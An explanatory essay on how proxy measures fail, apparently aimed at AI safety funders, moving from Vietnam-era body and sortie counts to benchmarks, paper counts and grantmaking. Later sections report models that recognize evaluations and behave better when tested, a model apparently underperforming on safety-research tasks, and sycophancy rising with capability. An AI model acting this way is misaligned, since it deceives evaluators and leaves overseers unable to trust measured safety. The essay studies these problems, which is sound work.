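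An accurate count would not have solved the larger problem. MACV's own estimate of enemy strength rose by 52,000 between January and August 1966, to 282,000. Enthoven's office found that the enemy lost large numbers of men only when it chose to stand and fight. So a low count might mean a unit was doing badly, or only that the enemy was avoiding it.

### Aircraft sorties

In its report for March 1966, MACV, the U.S. military command in Vietnam, listed a 16% rise in air strike sorties (flights by individual aircraft) among its signs of progress, while admitting that the enemy's strength was "largely undiminished." American aircraft eventually dropped about 4 million tons of bombs on South Vietnam. Commanders were left to count sorties and tonnage because they seldom knew what the bombs had hit. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, troops rarely made an adequate search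 afterward, pilots' reports were subjective, and forest and bad weather hid the results from cameras.

The rewards went to the services more than to individual officers. *The Limits of Air Power* (1989), by the historian Mark Clodfelter, describes how the Air Force and the Navy competed over sortie totals, each wanting to show it was doing its share. When bombs ran short in 1966, aircraft flew with partial loads. With 100 tons of bombs, a commander can fly 50 sorties carrying 2 tons each or 100 carrying 1 ton each. The second plan doubles the sortie count and exposes twice as many crews to enemy fire, but drops the same tonnage.

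There is less evidence that careers depended on sorties than on body counts. Nobody had to falsify the sortie count, because all of these flights took place. It still encouraged waste, because it measured the air forces' effort rather than their results. In Operation Attleboro, a two-month campaign in 1966, American aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance, about 12 tons for each reported enemy casualty. In May 1966, the Pentagon's own research agency had warned that military counts of this kind "only seem to measure escalation and effort."

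### The Hamlet Evaluation System

In the fall of 1966, McNamara asked the CIA to design a better measure of how much of the countryside the South Vietnamese government controlled. The resulting Hamlet Evaluation System went into use in January 1967. Each month more than 250 American district advisers graded about 13,000 hamlets from A to E on 18 indicators, such as Viet Cong activity, local defenses, schools and health care. A computer combined the grades into a rating for each hamlet.

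This was closer to the goal than counting bodies, since a government that protects and serves its villages is more likely to keep them. But the 18 indicators did not measure whether villagers were coming over to the government's side, which the program's head, Robert Komer, thought mattered most. Most advisers could not easily find out because they did not speak Vietnamese.

The advisers graded progress in the districts they were there to improve. One lieutenant lowered the security ratings of several hamlets after the enemy destroyed a South Vietnamese platoon nearby, and several colonels called him in to explain himself. Another adviser, after a similar experience, said "it may be a long time in hell before I downgrade another hamlet." A senior officer of the 25th Infantry Division tried to redraw the boundaries of three contested hamlets to turn them into one fairly secure hamlet. MACV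 also had a stake in good grades, and gave them to the press before checking them.

The ratings improved steadily through much of 1967, and by December 1969 more than 90% of the population lived in hamlets rated A, B or C. Westmoreland noted in May 1967 that the reports seemed distorted "on the optimistic side." Some of the later improvement was probably real, because the Viet Cong had suffered heavy losses in their 1968 offensive. Enthoven's former office also found that ratings rose most where local militia worked close to the hamlets, which would be unlikely if the ratings were purely invented. In Kinnard's survey, 75% of the generals said the system had weaknesses but was "about as good as could be devised." The ratings were useful for finding districts in trouble, as long as advisers felt free to report it.

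### How much of this was systems analysis

Many people blamed McNamara's analysts for the numbers used in the Vietnam War. Enthoven and Smith answered in *How Much Is Enough?* that their office had little part in running the war. The office's basic mission, according to a review in Time's *Books* pages, was to estimate what forces the country needed and what they would cost. Enthoven later told American Heritage, in the interview *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, that nobody in charge had shown serious interest in testing which operations worked, and that Westmoreland did not think he needed such analysis.

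The Pentagon's Systems Analysis office revised MACV's body counts downward and explained why officers inflated them. An officer who overstated enemy losses faced no penalty, while one who reported few had to explain why so many Americans had died. The office also argued that attrition could not work while the enemy controlled its own losses. In October 1966 Enthoven warned against overloading the new hamlet reports, which later filled about 90,000 pages a month. Thayer later collected the Pentagon's analyses of the war in the 12 volumes of *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*, but the analyses had little effect on how Westmoreland fought.

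But McNamara told MACV to measure everything it could, ordered the hamlet system and complained about low body counts. Officers had good reason to think he wanted high numbers. If his analysts take credit for his decisions on missiles, they also share responsibility for his demands in Vietnam.

Systems analysis could show that a figure was suspicious or irrelevant, as Enthoven's office did, but it had no way to make a captain in the field report honestly. Wohlstetter's air base study had not faced this problem, because it relied on distances, warning times and the effects of bombs, and no wing commander's promotion depended on the answer. In Vietnam, the people being judged supplied the data. So the defense largely clears the analysts of producing the false numbers, but anyone who adopts their method still has to decide who will report the data and what those people stand to gain.

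### Adding up a division

A measure can also mislead in peacetime, even when nobody is faking reports. In the 1970s the Army wanted a single number for the strength of a division so that it could compare NATO's forces in Europe with those of the Soviet Union and its allies. Its Concepts Analysis Agency devised Weapon Effectiveness Indices and Weighted Unit Values, or WEI/WUV.

The agency sorted weapons into nine categories and chose a reference weapon in each. It then scored every other weapon against the reference. For armored personnel carriers, which take infantry into battle, the formula was

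score = 0.3 × firepower + 0.3 × mobility + 0.15 × survivability + 0.25 × troops carried.

Each part had its own formula, and the one for mobility combined 11 terms in the first version. Panels of officers and other experts estimated whatever nobody could measure, and set a weight for each category by discussing their answers until they agreed. An analyst then multiplied the number of each type of weapon by its score and its category's weight, and added up the results. Part of Watts's worked example for an American division appears below.

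| Category | Weapons | Weapons × scores | Category weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 300 | 363 | 94 | 34,122 |
| Antitank weapons | 699 | 350 | 73 | 25,573 |
| Armored personnel carriers | 500 | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Artillery | 93 | 96 | 99 | 9,468 |
| Rifles and machine guns | 2,295 | 2,522 | 4 | 10,089 |
| Four other categories | | | | 28,445 |
| Whole division | | | | 122,696 |

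In this division, an M1 tank scores 1.31 and an older M60 scores 1.11. Replacing all 150 M60s with M1s would add 150 × 0.20 × 94 = 2,820 points. Adding 94 personnel carriers at 30 points each would add the same number. If budgets had depended on the total, an officer could have raised it more cheaply by buying carriers, whether or not the division had soldiers to put in them. Watts gives no example of anyone doing this, but the formula had no penalty for it.

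The total left out training, leadership, supplies, surprise and air power, where both sides thought NATO was ahead. It also ignored how weapons work together, so a division with tanks and no infantry still got full credit for the tanks. By this measure, the Soviet side's advantage on the ground in Central Europe was 1.5 to 1 in 1965 and 1.85 to 1 in 1977. The increase was a reason to worry about the trend in equipment, but the ratio couldn't reliably predict who would win a war.

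History suggests that the omissions mattered. The analyst Robert McQuie studied 80 defeats from the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli wars. Where he could identify the main reason for a defeat, it was the enemy's maneuvers in 64% of cases and losses from enemy fire in only 12%. In a larger set of 571 battles, defenders who faced about four times their number still won 36% of the time, while defenders who outnumbered the attackers won only 45%. Numbers may still matter, because a commander who attacks a larger force usually has some other advantage, such as surprise. WEI/WUV didn't count such advantages.

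Andrew Marshall concluded in 1986 that such scores helped in following long-term trends but did not predict the outcomes of battles. In 1992 E. B. Vandiver, who ran the agency that had invented WEI/WUV, said that nobody knew what the scores meant.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975), Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, described how the Bank had found a stable relationship between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy and tried to use it to control the money supply. The relationship soon broke down. Goodhart proposed that any statistical regularity will tend to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about British universities in 1997.

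The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a company in Texarkana was paid according to pupils' test scores and taught the pupils answers from the test. A developer that advertises its scores on AI benchmarks has a similar temptation. Campbell also cited the body count in Vietnam, which led to both false reports and a worse way of fighting. Sortie counts stayed accurate but distorted the air war, while the hamlet system suffered mostly from inflated grades.

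Neither law specifies how strong the pressure has to be, or when a reward might still be worthwhile. Both laws also differ from the optimizer's curse, which affects anyone who picks the highest of several noisy estimates, even if nobody changed their behavior to get picked.

### Paying for one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out when to reward a measure. Their central idea can be explained with only two tasks.

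Suppose a funder hires someone to test AI models. The tester spends effort x on finding flaws, which the funder can count, and effort y on working out which flaws are dangerous, which the funder can't observe. The tester gets a salary and a bonus p for each unit of x. The tester also enjoys the work, which is worth m per unit of effort on either task, and so does some of both even without a bonus. The effort costs the tester

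½x² + ½y² + cxy.

The number c shows how much work on one task makes the other more tiring. If c is 0, the tasks don't compete, and if it is close to 1, they compete for almost the same energy. The tester adds effort to each task until another unit would cost more than it brings in:

x + cy = m + p

y + cx = m

Solving these two equations gives

x = m/(1 + c) + p/(1 − c²)

y = m/(1 + c) − cp/(1 − c²).

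A higher bonus raises the counted effort and, if the tasks compete, lowers the uncounted effort. In the table, m is 7.5, c is 0.5, and each unit of counted effort is worth 6 to the funder. The last two columns show the change in net benefit, which is the value of the work minus the tester's cost of extra effort. The bonus cancels out because it only moves money from the funder to the tester.

| Bonus | Counted effort | Uncounted effort | Net change if uncounted effort is worth 6 | Net change if it is worth 12 |
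|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 4 | +4.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | +6 | −6 |
| 6 | 13 | 1 | 0 | −24 |

In the last row, the tester works harder overall and finds far more flaws, but hardly anyone is checking which flaws are dangerous. A funder who looked only at the number of flaws found would prefer this row.

If counted effort is worth v per unit and uncounted effort is worth w, the best bonus is

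p = v − cw.

If the tasks don't compete, the funder should pay a bonus equal to the full value of the counted work, which is 6. If the two kinds of work are equally valuable and c is 0.5, the best bonus is 3. If the uncounted work is worth twice as much, the best bonus is zero, and the funder should pay a flat salary. The best bonus is larger when c is negative, which happens if finding flaws makes it easier to judge them. Rewarding the count then improves both tasks.

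Holmström and Milgrom also give luck as a reason to keep the bonus small. If the number of flaws a tester finds depends partly on which model the tester happens to get, a bonus makes the tester's income risky. One of their remedies is to divide the job, so that one person finds flaws for a bonus and another judges them for a salary.

### When a measure holds up

The two-task formula assumes that the tester can't cheat. Suppose instead that the tester can report z false flaws, at a cost in effort of ½kz². The number k is large if false reports are hard to make. The tester then invents p/k flaws, and the best bonus falls to

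p = (v − cw) / (1 + (1 − c²)/k).

When both kinds of work are worth 6 and c is 0.5, the best bonus without cheating is 3. If the tester can cheat and k is 0.75, the best bonus drops to 1.5. At that bonus, if each unit of real effort finds one flaw, the tester finds 7 real flaws and invents 2 more. If faking took no effort, the best bonus would be zero. This calculation counts only the effort wasted on faking, so the case against a bonus is stronger if the false reports also mislead someone.

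A funder can therefore reward a measure more safely when it is hard to fake. The 25th Infantry Division gave ten times as many points for a captured machine gun as for a possible kill. A platoon could report a kill that never happened, but it would have had to produce the gun to get points for capturing one. Similarly, the funder could count only flaws that the tester reports with instructions for reproducing them.

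The measure also has to be close to the goal, meaning that little of the value lies in work it leaves out. The sortie count showed that a measure can be hard to fake without being close to the goal. The tester's count would be closer if the funder counted only dangerous flaws, but then someone would have to judge which flaws are dangerous, and that person should not be the tester.

Independent checks make faking riskier. Enthoven told American Heritage that the services understated costs to get their programs approved, so his office made its own cost estimates for weapons such as the B-70. Its estimates were often considerably higher. A funder could check just a sample of results. If another team tries to reproduce a random tenth of the flaws the tester reports, an invented flaw has a 90% chance of earning a bonus and a 10% chance of being caught. Any penalty larger than nine bonuses would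 then make inventing flaws lose money on average. In Vietnam, there were no such checks or penalties.

Finally, a funder can collect a measure without rewarding it. The funder might use the count of flaws to help decide which models to study next, without changing the tester's salary. This is the safest choice when the measure is easy to fake or misses a lot, but it is hard to sustain. Colonel Donald Siebert commanded a brigade in Vietnam under a general who put no special pressure on body counts. When his count was low, Siebert still reviewed his tactics, his intelligence and whether his men were too cautious. He concluded that they were doing their job of protecting the area and that the enemy was avoiding them, but a less confident officer might have tried to raise the count.

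## Papers, benchmarks and other measures of AI safety progress

A funder of AI safety research can count a grantee's papers or the people a fellowship has trained, or check how much a new method improves a benchmark score. Scores matter more now that AI systems do part of the research, because these systems can work toward a number with little supervision. All these measures are proxies, and applicants know that funders look at them.

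### Papers

Counting papers made some sense when papers were hard to write. *What Counts as Impact?* (Turner, 2026) discusses an essay by the biologist Ran Blekhman, who argues that the effort behind a paper used to be evidence of other results, such as a student who had learned a skill or a dataset that others could use. Now anyone can produce a plausible manuscript in an afternoon without doing any research, and Blekhman argues that a paper no longer reliably represents the science behind it.

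The change is visible at arXiv, the largest server for papers that have not yet gone through peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions therefore grew by about 10% a year for eight years and then 40% a year for two. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. Some of the extra papers had value, but they contributed to almost 9,000 support tickets that month, and arXiv relies on volunteer moderators.

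On October 1, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month as a stopgap. Rejected papers count toward the limit (Avasthi, 2026). Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%, so the cap may have slowed growth a little, though one month is too short to tell. The blogger telescoper (2026) noted that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so five co-authors can take turns and submit ten papers a month.

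A funder comparing a team's output over time has to allow for this growth. A team that doubled its papers between 2024 and 2026 only kept pace with arXiv as a whole. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold, so the same team's share of that category fell by about two thirds.

Avasthi objects that the cap makes the volume of published science depend on how much time moderators have. Researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now go from question to result in days, and Avasthi considers this real science. That is probably true of some of the new papers, but counting papers gives them the same weight as papers with no research behind them. In terms of the two-task model, faking now takes little effort, so the best reward for the number of papers is close to zero.

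Paper counts also miss much of what AI safety researchers produce. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community that trains, funds and publishes its own researchers outside universities and keeps pace with the latest model releases. A funder could count blog posts too, but those are even easier to produce than papers. Counting readers would not help much. One of Turner's papers got 409 views in about a year and a half, while a blog post explaining it got 5,000 in a day. Because page views are easy to inflate, Turner does not conclude that the post was more valuable.

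Turner suggests that hiring committees ask, for each item on a CV, what goal it advanced and what evidence shows this. A funder could ask the same questions about a safety paper, and look for a developer that used the result or another team that reproduced it. Because this takes time, a funder with 50 applicants who have written 40 papers each won't check all 2,000, but it could ask each applicant to pick three and check those 150.

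### People trained and placed

Fellowships usually report how many participants went on to work in AI safety. This number is harder to fake than a paper, because a funder can confirm the jobs with employers. It is also a more direct measure of progress if the field lacks researchers.

The reports are less informative than they look, partly because many alumni do not reply. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, surveyed the alumni of its first four programs in 2024. Only 72 people, or 46% of the alumni, answered, and 78% of them were doing alignment research or similar work. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were doing such work, to about 90%, if all of them were. People with good news are more likely to answer a survey, so the share was probably below 78%.

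Even a complete survey would not show what the program had changed. Suppose a fellowship spends $4 million on 100 people and 80 of them find jobs in AI safety, or $50,000 per placement. If 60 of them would have found such jobs anyway, the program added 20 researchers at $200,000 each. A manager could raise the placement rate to 95% by admitting people who are already likely to be hired, but this might reduce the program's effect to almost nothing. The manager would not have to misreport anything, much as the air forces in Vietnam raised their sortie counts with real flights.

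A funder could get a better estimate by following the applicants who narrowly missed admission. If 80% of the fellows and 60% of the near misses are working in AI safety two years later, the program probably accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points. Even this estimate can overstate the program's effect. If a fellow fills one of a laboratory's ten openings, somebody else does not get that job, and the field gains only the difference between the two candidates.

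Placement counts also leave out how good the researchers are, especially at choosing problems worth working on, a skill researchers call taste. In the comments on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, one person with experience of training programs recalled that MATS emphasized taste heavily, at least through 2024, with mixed results. Another thought the effort had failed because nobody had a good way to tell whether participants were getting better. These are only two people's opinions, but if they are right, a fellowship could double its placements without producing more people who can set a research direction.

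### Benchmarks that measure capability

Benchmarks have influenced research funding for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 DARPA speech recognition test in which the most advanced AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods. The result contributed to a long decline in funding. Interest returned after a neural network won an image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. The 1987 test may have measured the participating systems accurately, but it couldn't show what other approaches would achieve with more data and computing power.

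Larger and better-trained models also tend to score higher on almost any test, including many labeled as safety tests. A developer can then present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this problem in *Safetywashing*, which is their name for the practice.

They started with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted combination that best separated the models. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation across all 12 tests, and they used it as each model's capability score. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with the formula

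rank correlation = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Suppose the five most capable models, in order, come 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on a safety test. Four models are out of place by one rank, so S is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

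| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral judgments | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
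| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% | −66.8% |

For comparison, American students' mathematics scores on the two main college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of 81.5%. The correlation between these models' scores on TruthfulQA and on a capability test is about as strong. The sycophancy result is more worrying, since the more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

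These correlations help a funder judge counterfactual impact. AI companies will make their models more capable with or without philanthropy, so a score that rises with capability will probably rise without the grant. A funder gets more for its money by supporting work on problems like sycophancy, where capability alone did not help.

Training models to be truthful and helpful may explain some of the correlation, but not most of it. The companies that built the most capable models in 2024 also spent the most on this training, so safety research might have produced the high scores. But in Ren and colleagues' results for base models, which have not been through this training, the correlation was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench.

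The formula used to score a test can matter as much as the choice of test. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Suppose one model gives every answer with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another gives every answer with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. A common measure called the Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, and lower scores are better. The first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, so the first looks much better calibrated only because it gets more answers right. Across the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that compares only stated confidence with actual success rates had a correlation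 of 20.1%.

Developers do not always respect such distinctions. BBQ, a test of bias, includes easy control questions whose answers are given in the text. Scores on those questions correlate closely with capability (76.8%), but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety metric.

A benchmark can have a low correlation with capability and still be bad. Random numbers would have a correlation of about zero, and Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not show that a test is good. Benchmarks that correlate highly with capability can be useful too, because a model that knows which household chemicals are dangerous to mix is safer for most users, regardless of why it knows.

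A funder can avoid most of the confusion by asking grantees to test the same model with and without their method. Suppose this year's model scores 72 with a team's method, and last year's model scored 60 without it. If this year's model scores 70 without the method, the method added only 2 of those 12 points. Ren and colleagues also recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, since they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be highly correlated.

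### Whether safety tests agree with each other

Researchers have since asked what safety benchmarks measure apart from capability. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found patterns that weaken the claims people base on the scores. The paper makes eight recommendations. The first is to define what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

If two tests measure the same thing, they should rank models in roughly the same order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied this check to 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label generally agreed, but safety tests often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between tests with the same label were frequently near zero or negative. A funder who learns that a method improved refusal on one benchmark therefore has little reason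 to expect it to improve refusal on another.

Tests of the same safety concept may disagree even if they are well built. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* allows that many safety concepts have several parts. A model could be strict about weapons and careless about fraud, in which case two sound tests of refusal would disagree. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) considers the same possibility, asking whether a model has a single tendency to refuse before asking whether HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, measures it.

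*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites an analysis by Gringras, which found that results on one safety benchmark hardly generalized to others. Most of the variation in scores came from particular combinations of model and benchmark.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Model B | 70 | 80 | 75 |

Model A can score as safer than model B on one test and less safe on another, and averaging the scores hides the disagreement. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* looks for the source of such differences in how each test works. Many harm benchmarks use another AI model to judge the answers, but they differ in their prompts, judge, scoring and threshold for counting an answer as harmful. Two teams could get different results for the same model because one uses a stricter judge.

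The more practical test is whether a score predicts how a model behaves elsewhere. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. After adjustment for general knowledge, the combined safety score had a correlation of +0.60 with success at ordinary tasks and −0.41 with safe behavior on a separate test of misalignment. One of the comparisons included only 19 models, so the −0.41 could easily be chance and is weak evidence that models with better safety scores behave worse. The gap between the two correlations is more reliable, at 1.00 with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.48. The combined score therefore followed success at ordinary tasks much more closely than it followed safe behavior.

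One of the four, AgentHarm, did better. Its scores correlated at +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. The agreement is not surprising, because the two tests measure overlapping things, but it suggests that a narrow test of compliance with harmful requests can work. A funder of work on jailbreaks could reasonably use such a test, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of safety in general.

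### Models that recognize a test

Even a well-designed benchmark can mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. An AI model can learn to recognize tests during training, without any engineer planning the deception. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports increased signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated.

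Small changes in a model's ability to recognize tests could produce large false gains in measured safety. Suppose a model breaks its developer's rules in 10% of ordinary tasks but never does so when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a violation rate of 2%. If the next version behaves no better but recognizes 95% of tests, they will measure 0.5%. The new version looks four times as safe, and a funder might credit safety research for the apparent improvement.

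Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic or by checking how models behave in actual use. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it. A funder that wants to know whether test scores predict how models behave in use might therefore do more good by paying for better monitoring than for another benchmark. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) also argue that better tools for measuring safety are urgently needed.

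### The dispute over ambition

Researchers also respond to what funders and employers can see, and some think this has made the field too cautious. In May 2026 the researcher Dan Braun wrote that AI safety researchers should typically choose much more ambitious problems, but that jobs and funding favor less risky topics. He argued that ambitious proposals are hard to evaluate because they usually lack good short-term milestones. He also wanted to thank people who had taken risks on directions that had not worked out.

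Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, agreed about jobs, since many are at AI companies that push people toward whatever problems matter at the moment, but he did not agree about funding. He also thought people on the forum were already too enthusiastic about ambitious new directions. His main example was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers. He called it "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall" because the people who worked on it could have done something more useful. He added that its ambitious spirit had probably made the research worse, and wished researchers had claimed progress more carefully or turned to practical uses sooner. He was glad, though, that the Alignment Research Center, which works on theory, had tried its own ambitious program.

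A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving said the organization had granted about $40 million over the previous year for one kind of ambitious work, which uses mathematics to seek stronger assurance that AI systems are safe. That is about 11% of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025, or 4% of what it expects to give in 2026. The grantmaker thought this limited how strong the bias in funding could be, but did not think it was enough. Braun replied that ambitious researchers could often get funding, but that some could earn ten times as much by doing less risky work at an AI company.

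Braun and Shlegeris disagree mainly about the expected value of ambitious research, and neither gave an estimate. The usual measures would not settle the disagreement. Interpretability produced many papers and trained many people, so a funder who counted those would have judged it a success. But Shlegeris's objection is about what the same people would have done otherwise, which counting their output cannot measure. The case also weakens the idea that visible measures always favor modest work, because an ambitious field can produce many visible results along the way.

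A record of successes would not help much either. Suppose an ambitious project has a 2% chance of achieving something worth 100 units, and a modest one has an 80% chance of achieving something worth 1. The ambitious project is worth 2 units on average and the modest one 0.8. But if a funder pays for ten ambitious projects, there is an 82% chance that all of them fail, and the funder could not then tell whether the chance of success had been 2% or zero. If a grantmaker's career depends on the share of grants that succeed, the modest projects look far better.

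Others in the discussion questioned whether to encourage ambition. One argued that trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because people ignore interesting results they don't yet know how to scale up. Another noted that narrow projects give quick feedback, which matters most for newcomers. Braun agreed that new researchers should do narrow work, provided they know why they are doing it. A funder could follow both pieces of advice by judging a first project on its results and a long program on what the researchers learned, including what they ruled out.

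### Research scored by a number

AI systems may soon do much of the narrow work. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, November 2026) proposed a large benchmark to measure how well AI models do safety research. According to frmsaul, AI companies' main plan for alignment is to have AI speed up safety research, and the easiest work to hand over is "number-go-up tasks", whose results anyone can check from a score. In an auditing game, for example, researchers give a model a hidden goal and see whether an investigator can find it. Because the results are easy to check, people can give such tasks even to an AI system they do not fully trust.

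Companies already measure progress on tasks similar to safety research that help build more capable AI. Smaller benchmarks cover parts of safety research, such as auditing, but none covers the whole field. frmsaul thinks a broad benchmark would show researchers which tasks they can delegate and to which models, and would give companies a public ranking to compete on. It might also reveal a model that underperforms on purpose. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when told the work was safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks described as capabilities research.

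A single low score could not show that a model is reluctant to do safety research, because the model may just be bad at it. The benchmark would need pairs of tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. It would also need to work on models that recognize benchmarks, since a reluctant model could hide its reluctance by trying hard on a test it recognizes.

frmsaul admits that automation has limits. "Human researchers still have to decide which metrics are worth maximizing and why." Some of the most important problems also resist scoring, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. These limits put a ceiling on the gain. If scored tasks take up half of a researcher's time and AI does them instantly, the researcher can get through at most twice as much work. If they take up 90%, the limit is ten times as much. In either case, the choice of what to measure becomes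 a larger part of the job, and mistakes in it become more expensive, because AI systems will pursue a bad metric just as quickly as a good one.

Automated research also makes the optimizer's curse worse. Suppose an AI system tries 1,000 methods that have no effect, and random error shifts each score by about a point. The best method will typically appear to gain about 3 points. A human team that could try only ten would see a false gain of about 1.5 points. Retesting the winner on new tasks removes this bias, and a funder can make a retest a condition of the grant.

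Some of this research would also make AI more capable, though frmsaul expects the effect to be small because companies already put so much talent and money into capabilities. That is reasonable for most tasks, but frmsaul's example of such research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and a few commercial successes of that size could outweigh many harmless projects.

### Whether to trust any measure

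frmsaul justifies the benchmark with a familiar saying: "If you can't measure it, you can't improve it." Gasser and colleagues argue almost the reverse, that any measure of AI will decay once developers compete on it. They are writing about the oversight of AI systems and not about grants, but a benchmark that companies race to win is what they have in mind.

The saying is too strong for human researchers, who have often improved things before anyone could score them, as RAND's analysts improved their criteria. It is closer to the truth for AI systems, because developers train many of them by rewarding a score and may have nothing to train on without one. A funder without any measure is in between, because it can learn from argument and experience but will find it hard to notice when its judgment is wrong.

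Gasser and colleagues also go too far when they write that AI models adapt to tests during the tests, with no person in between. This can happen when a developer trains a model directly on a benchmark. In most evaluations, though, the model does not change during the test, and the score affects later models only if people use it to choose training data or decide which version to release. Developers can keep a test out of training, although they sometimes fail. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data.

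But the two positions are compatible on the main point. Gasser and colleagues still favor measurement, and write that decay makes it "inherently unstable", not useless. They propose that every major evaluation should expire unless someone shows that it still works. Warning signs include a sudden rise to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences among the best systems, and gains that do not appear in real use. Their closing example is the Hubble telescope, whose mirror had the wrong shape because the instruments that checked it were faulty. The example supports frmsaul's position equally, because a second, independent measurement would have caught the error before launch.

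The tasks in AISafetyResearchBench could have an expiry date. Each year, its managers could write new tasks of similar difficulty and test the same models on both sets. If models had gained 20 points since the previous year on the old tasks but only 5 on the new ones, most of the apparent progress would come from familiarity with the test. Running both sets for a while would also let funders compare results across years, which they couldn't do if each set were retired as soon as it was replaced.

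Gasser and colleagues also recommend using several measures that limit each other, instead of combining them into one score. This would make it harder for a company to hide a loss in one area behind a gain in another. But safety benchmarks disagree so much that a long list lets grantees choose which results to report. If a method does nothing, and each of ten unrelated benchmarks has a 10% chance of showing a gain by luck, there is a 65% chance that at least one will, and the grantee can report only that one. To prevent this, the funder and the grantee should agree on the benchmarks before the work starts, and the grantee should report the results of all of them.

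## Funding by expert judgment

Agreeing on benchmarks before the work starts makes results harder to embellish, but someone still has to decide who gets the money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job for AI safety. If together they direct $1 billion a year, each directs an average of $17 million to $33 million. They look at papers, references and past projects, but have no formula for turning these into a decision.

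### Net assessment

The Pentagon had an office that worked in a similar way. James Schlesinger, who had doubted that technique could replace judgment, became secretary of defense in 1973 and put Andrew Marshall, a former RAND colleague, in charge of a new Office of Net Assessment. Marshall ran it until 2015.

A net assessment compared the United States with a rival in one area, such as naval power, over many years. In a 1972 memorandum, *The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments*, Marshall described the purpose as diagnostic. The staff would show where each side was efficient, wasteful or ahead, but would not recommend how many ships to buy. Assessments described the main trends, the differences between the two sides and the most important uncertainties, and ended with problems and opportunities for the secretary to consider.

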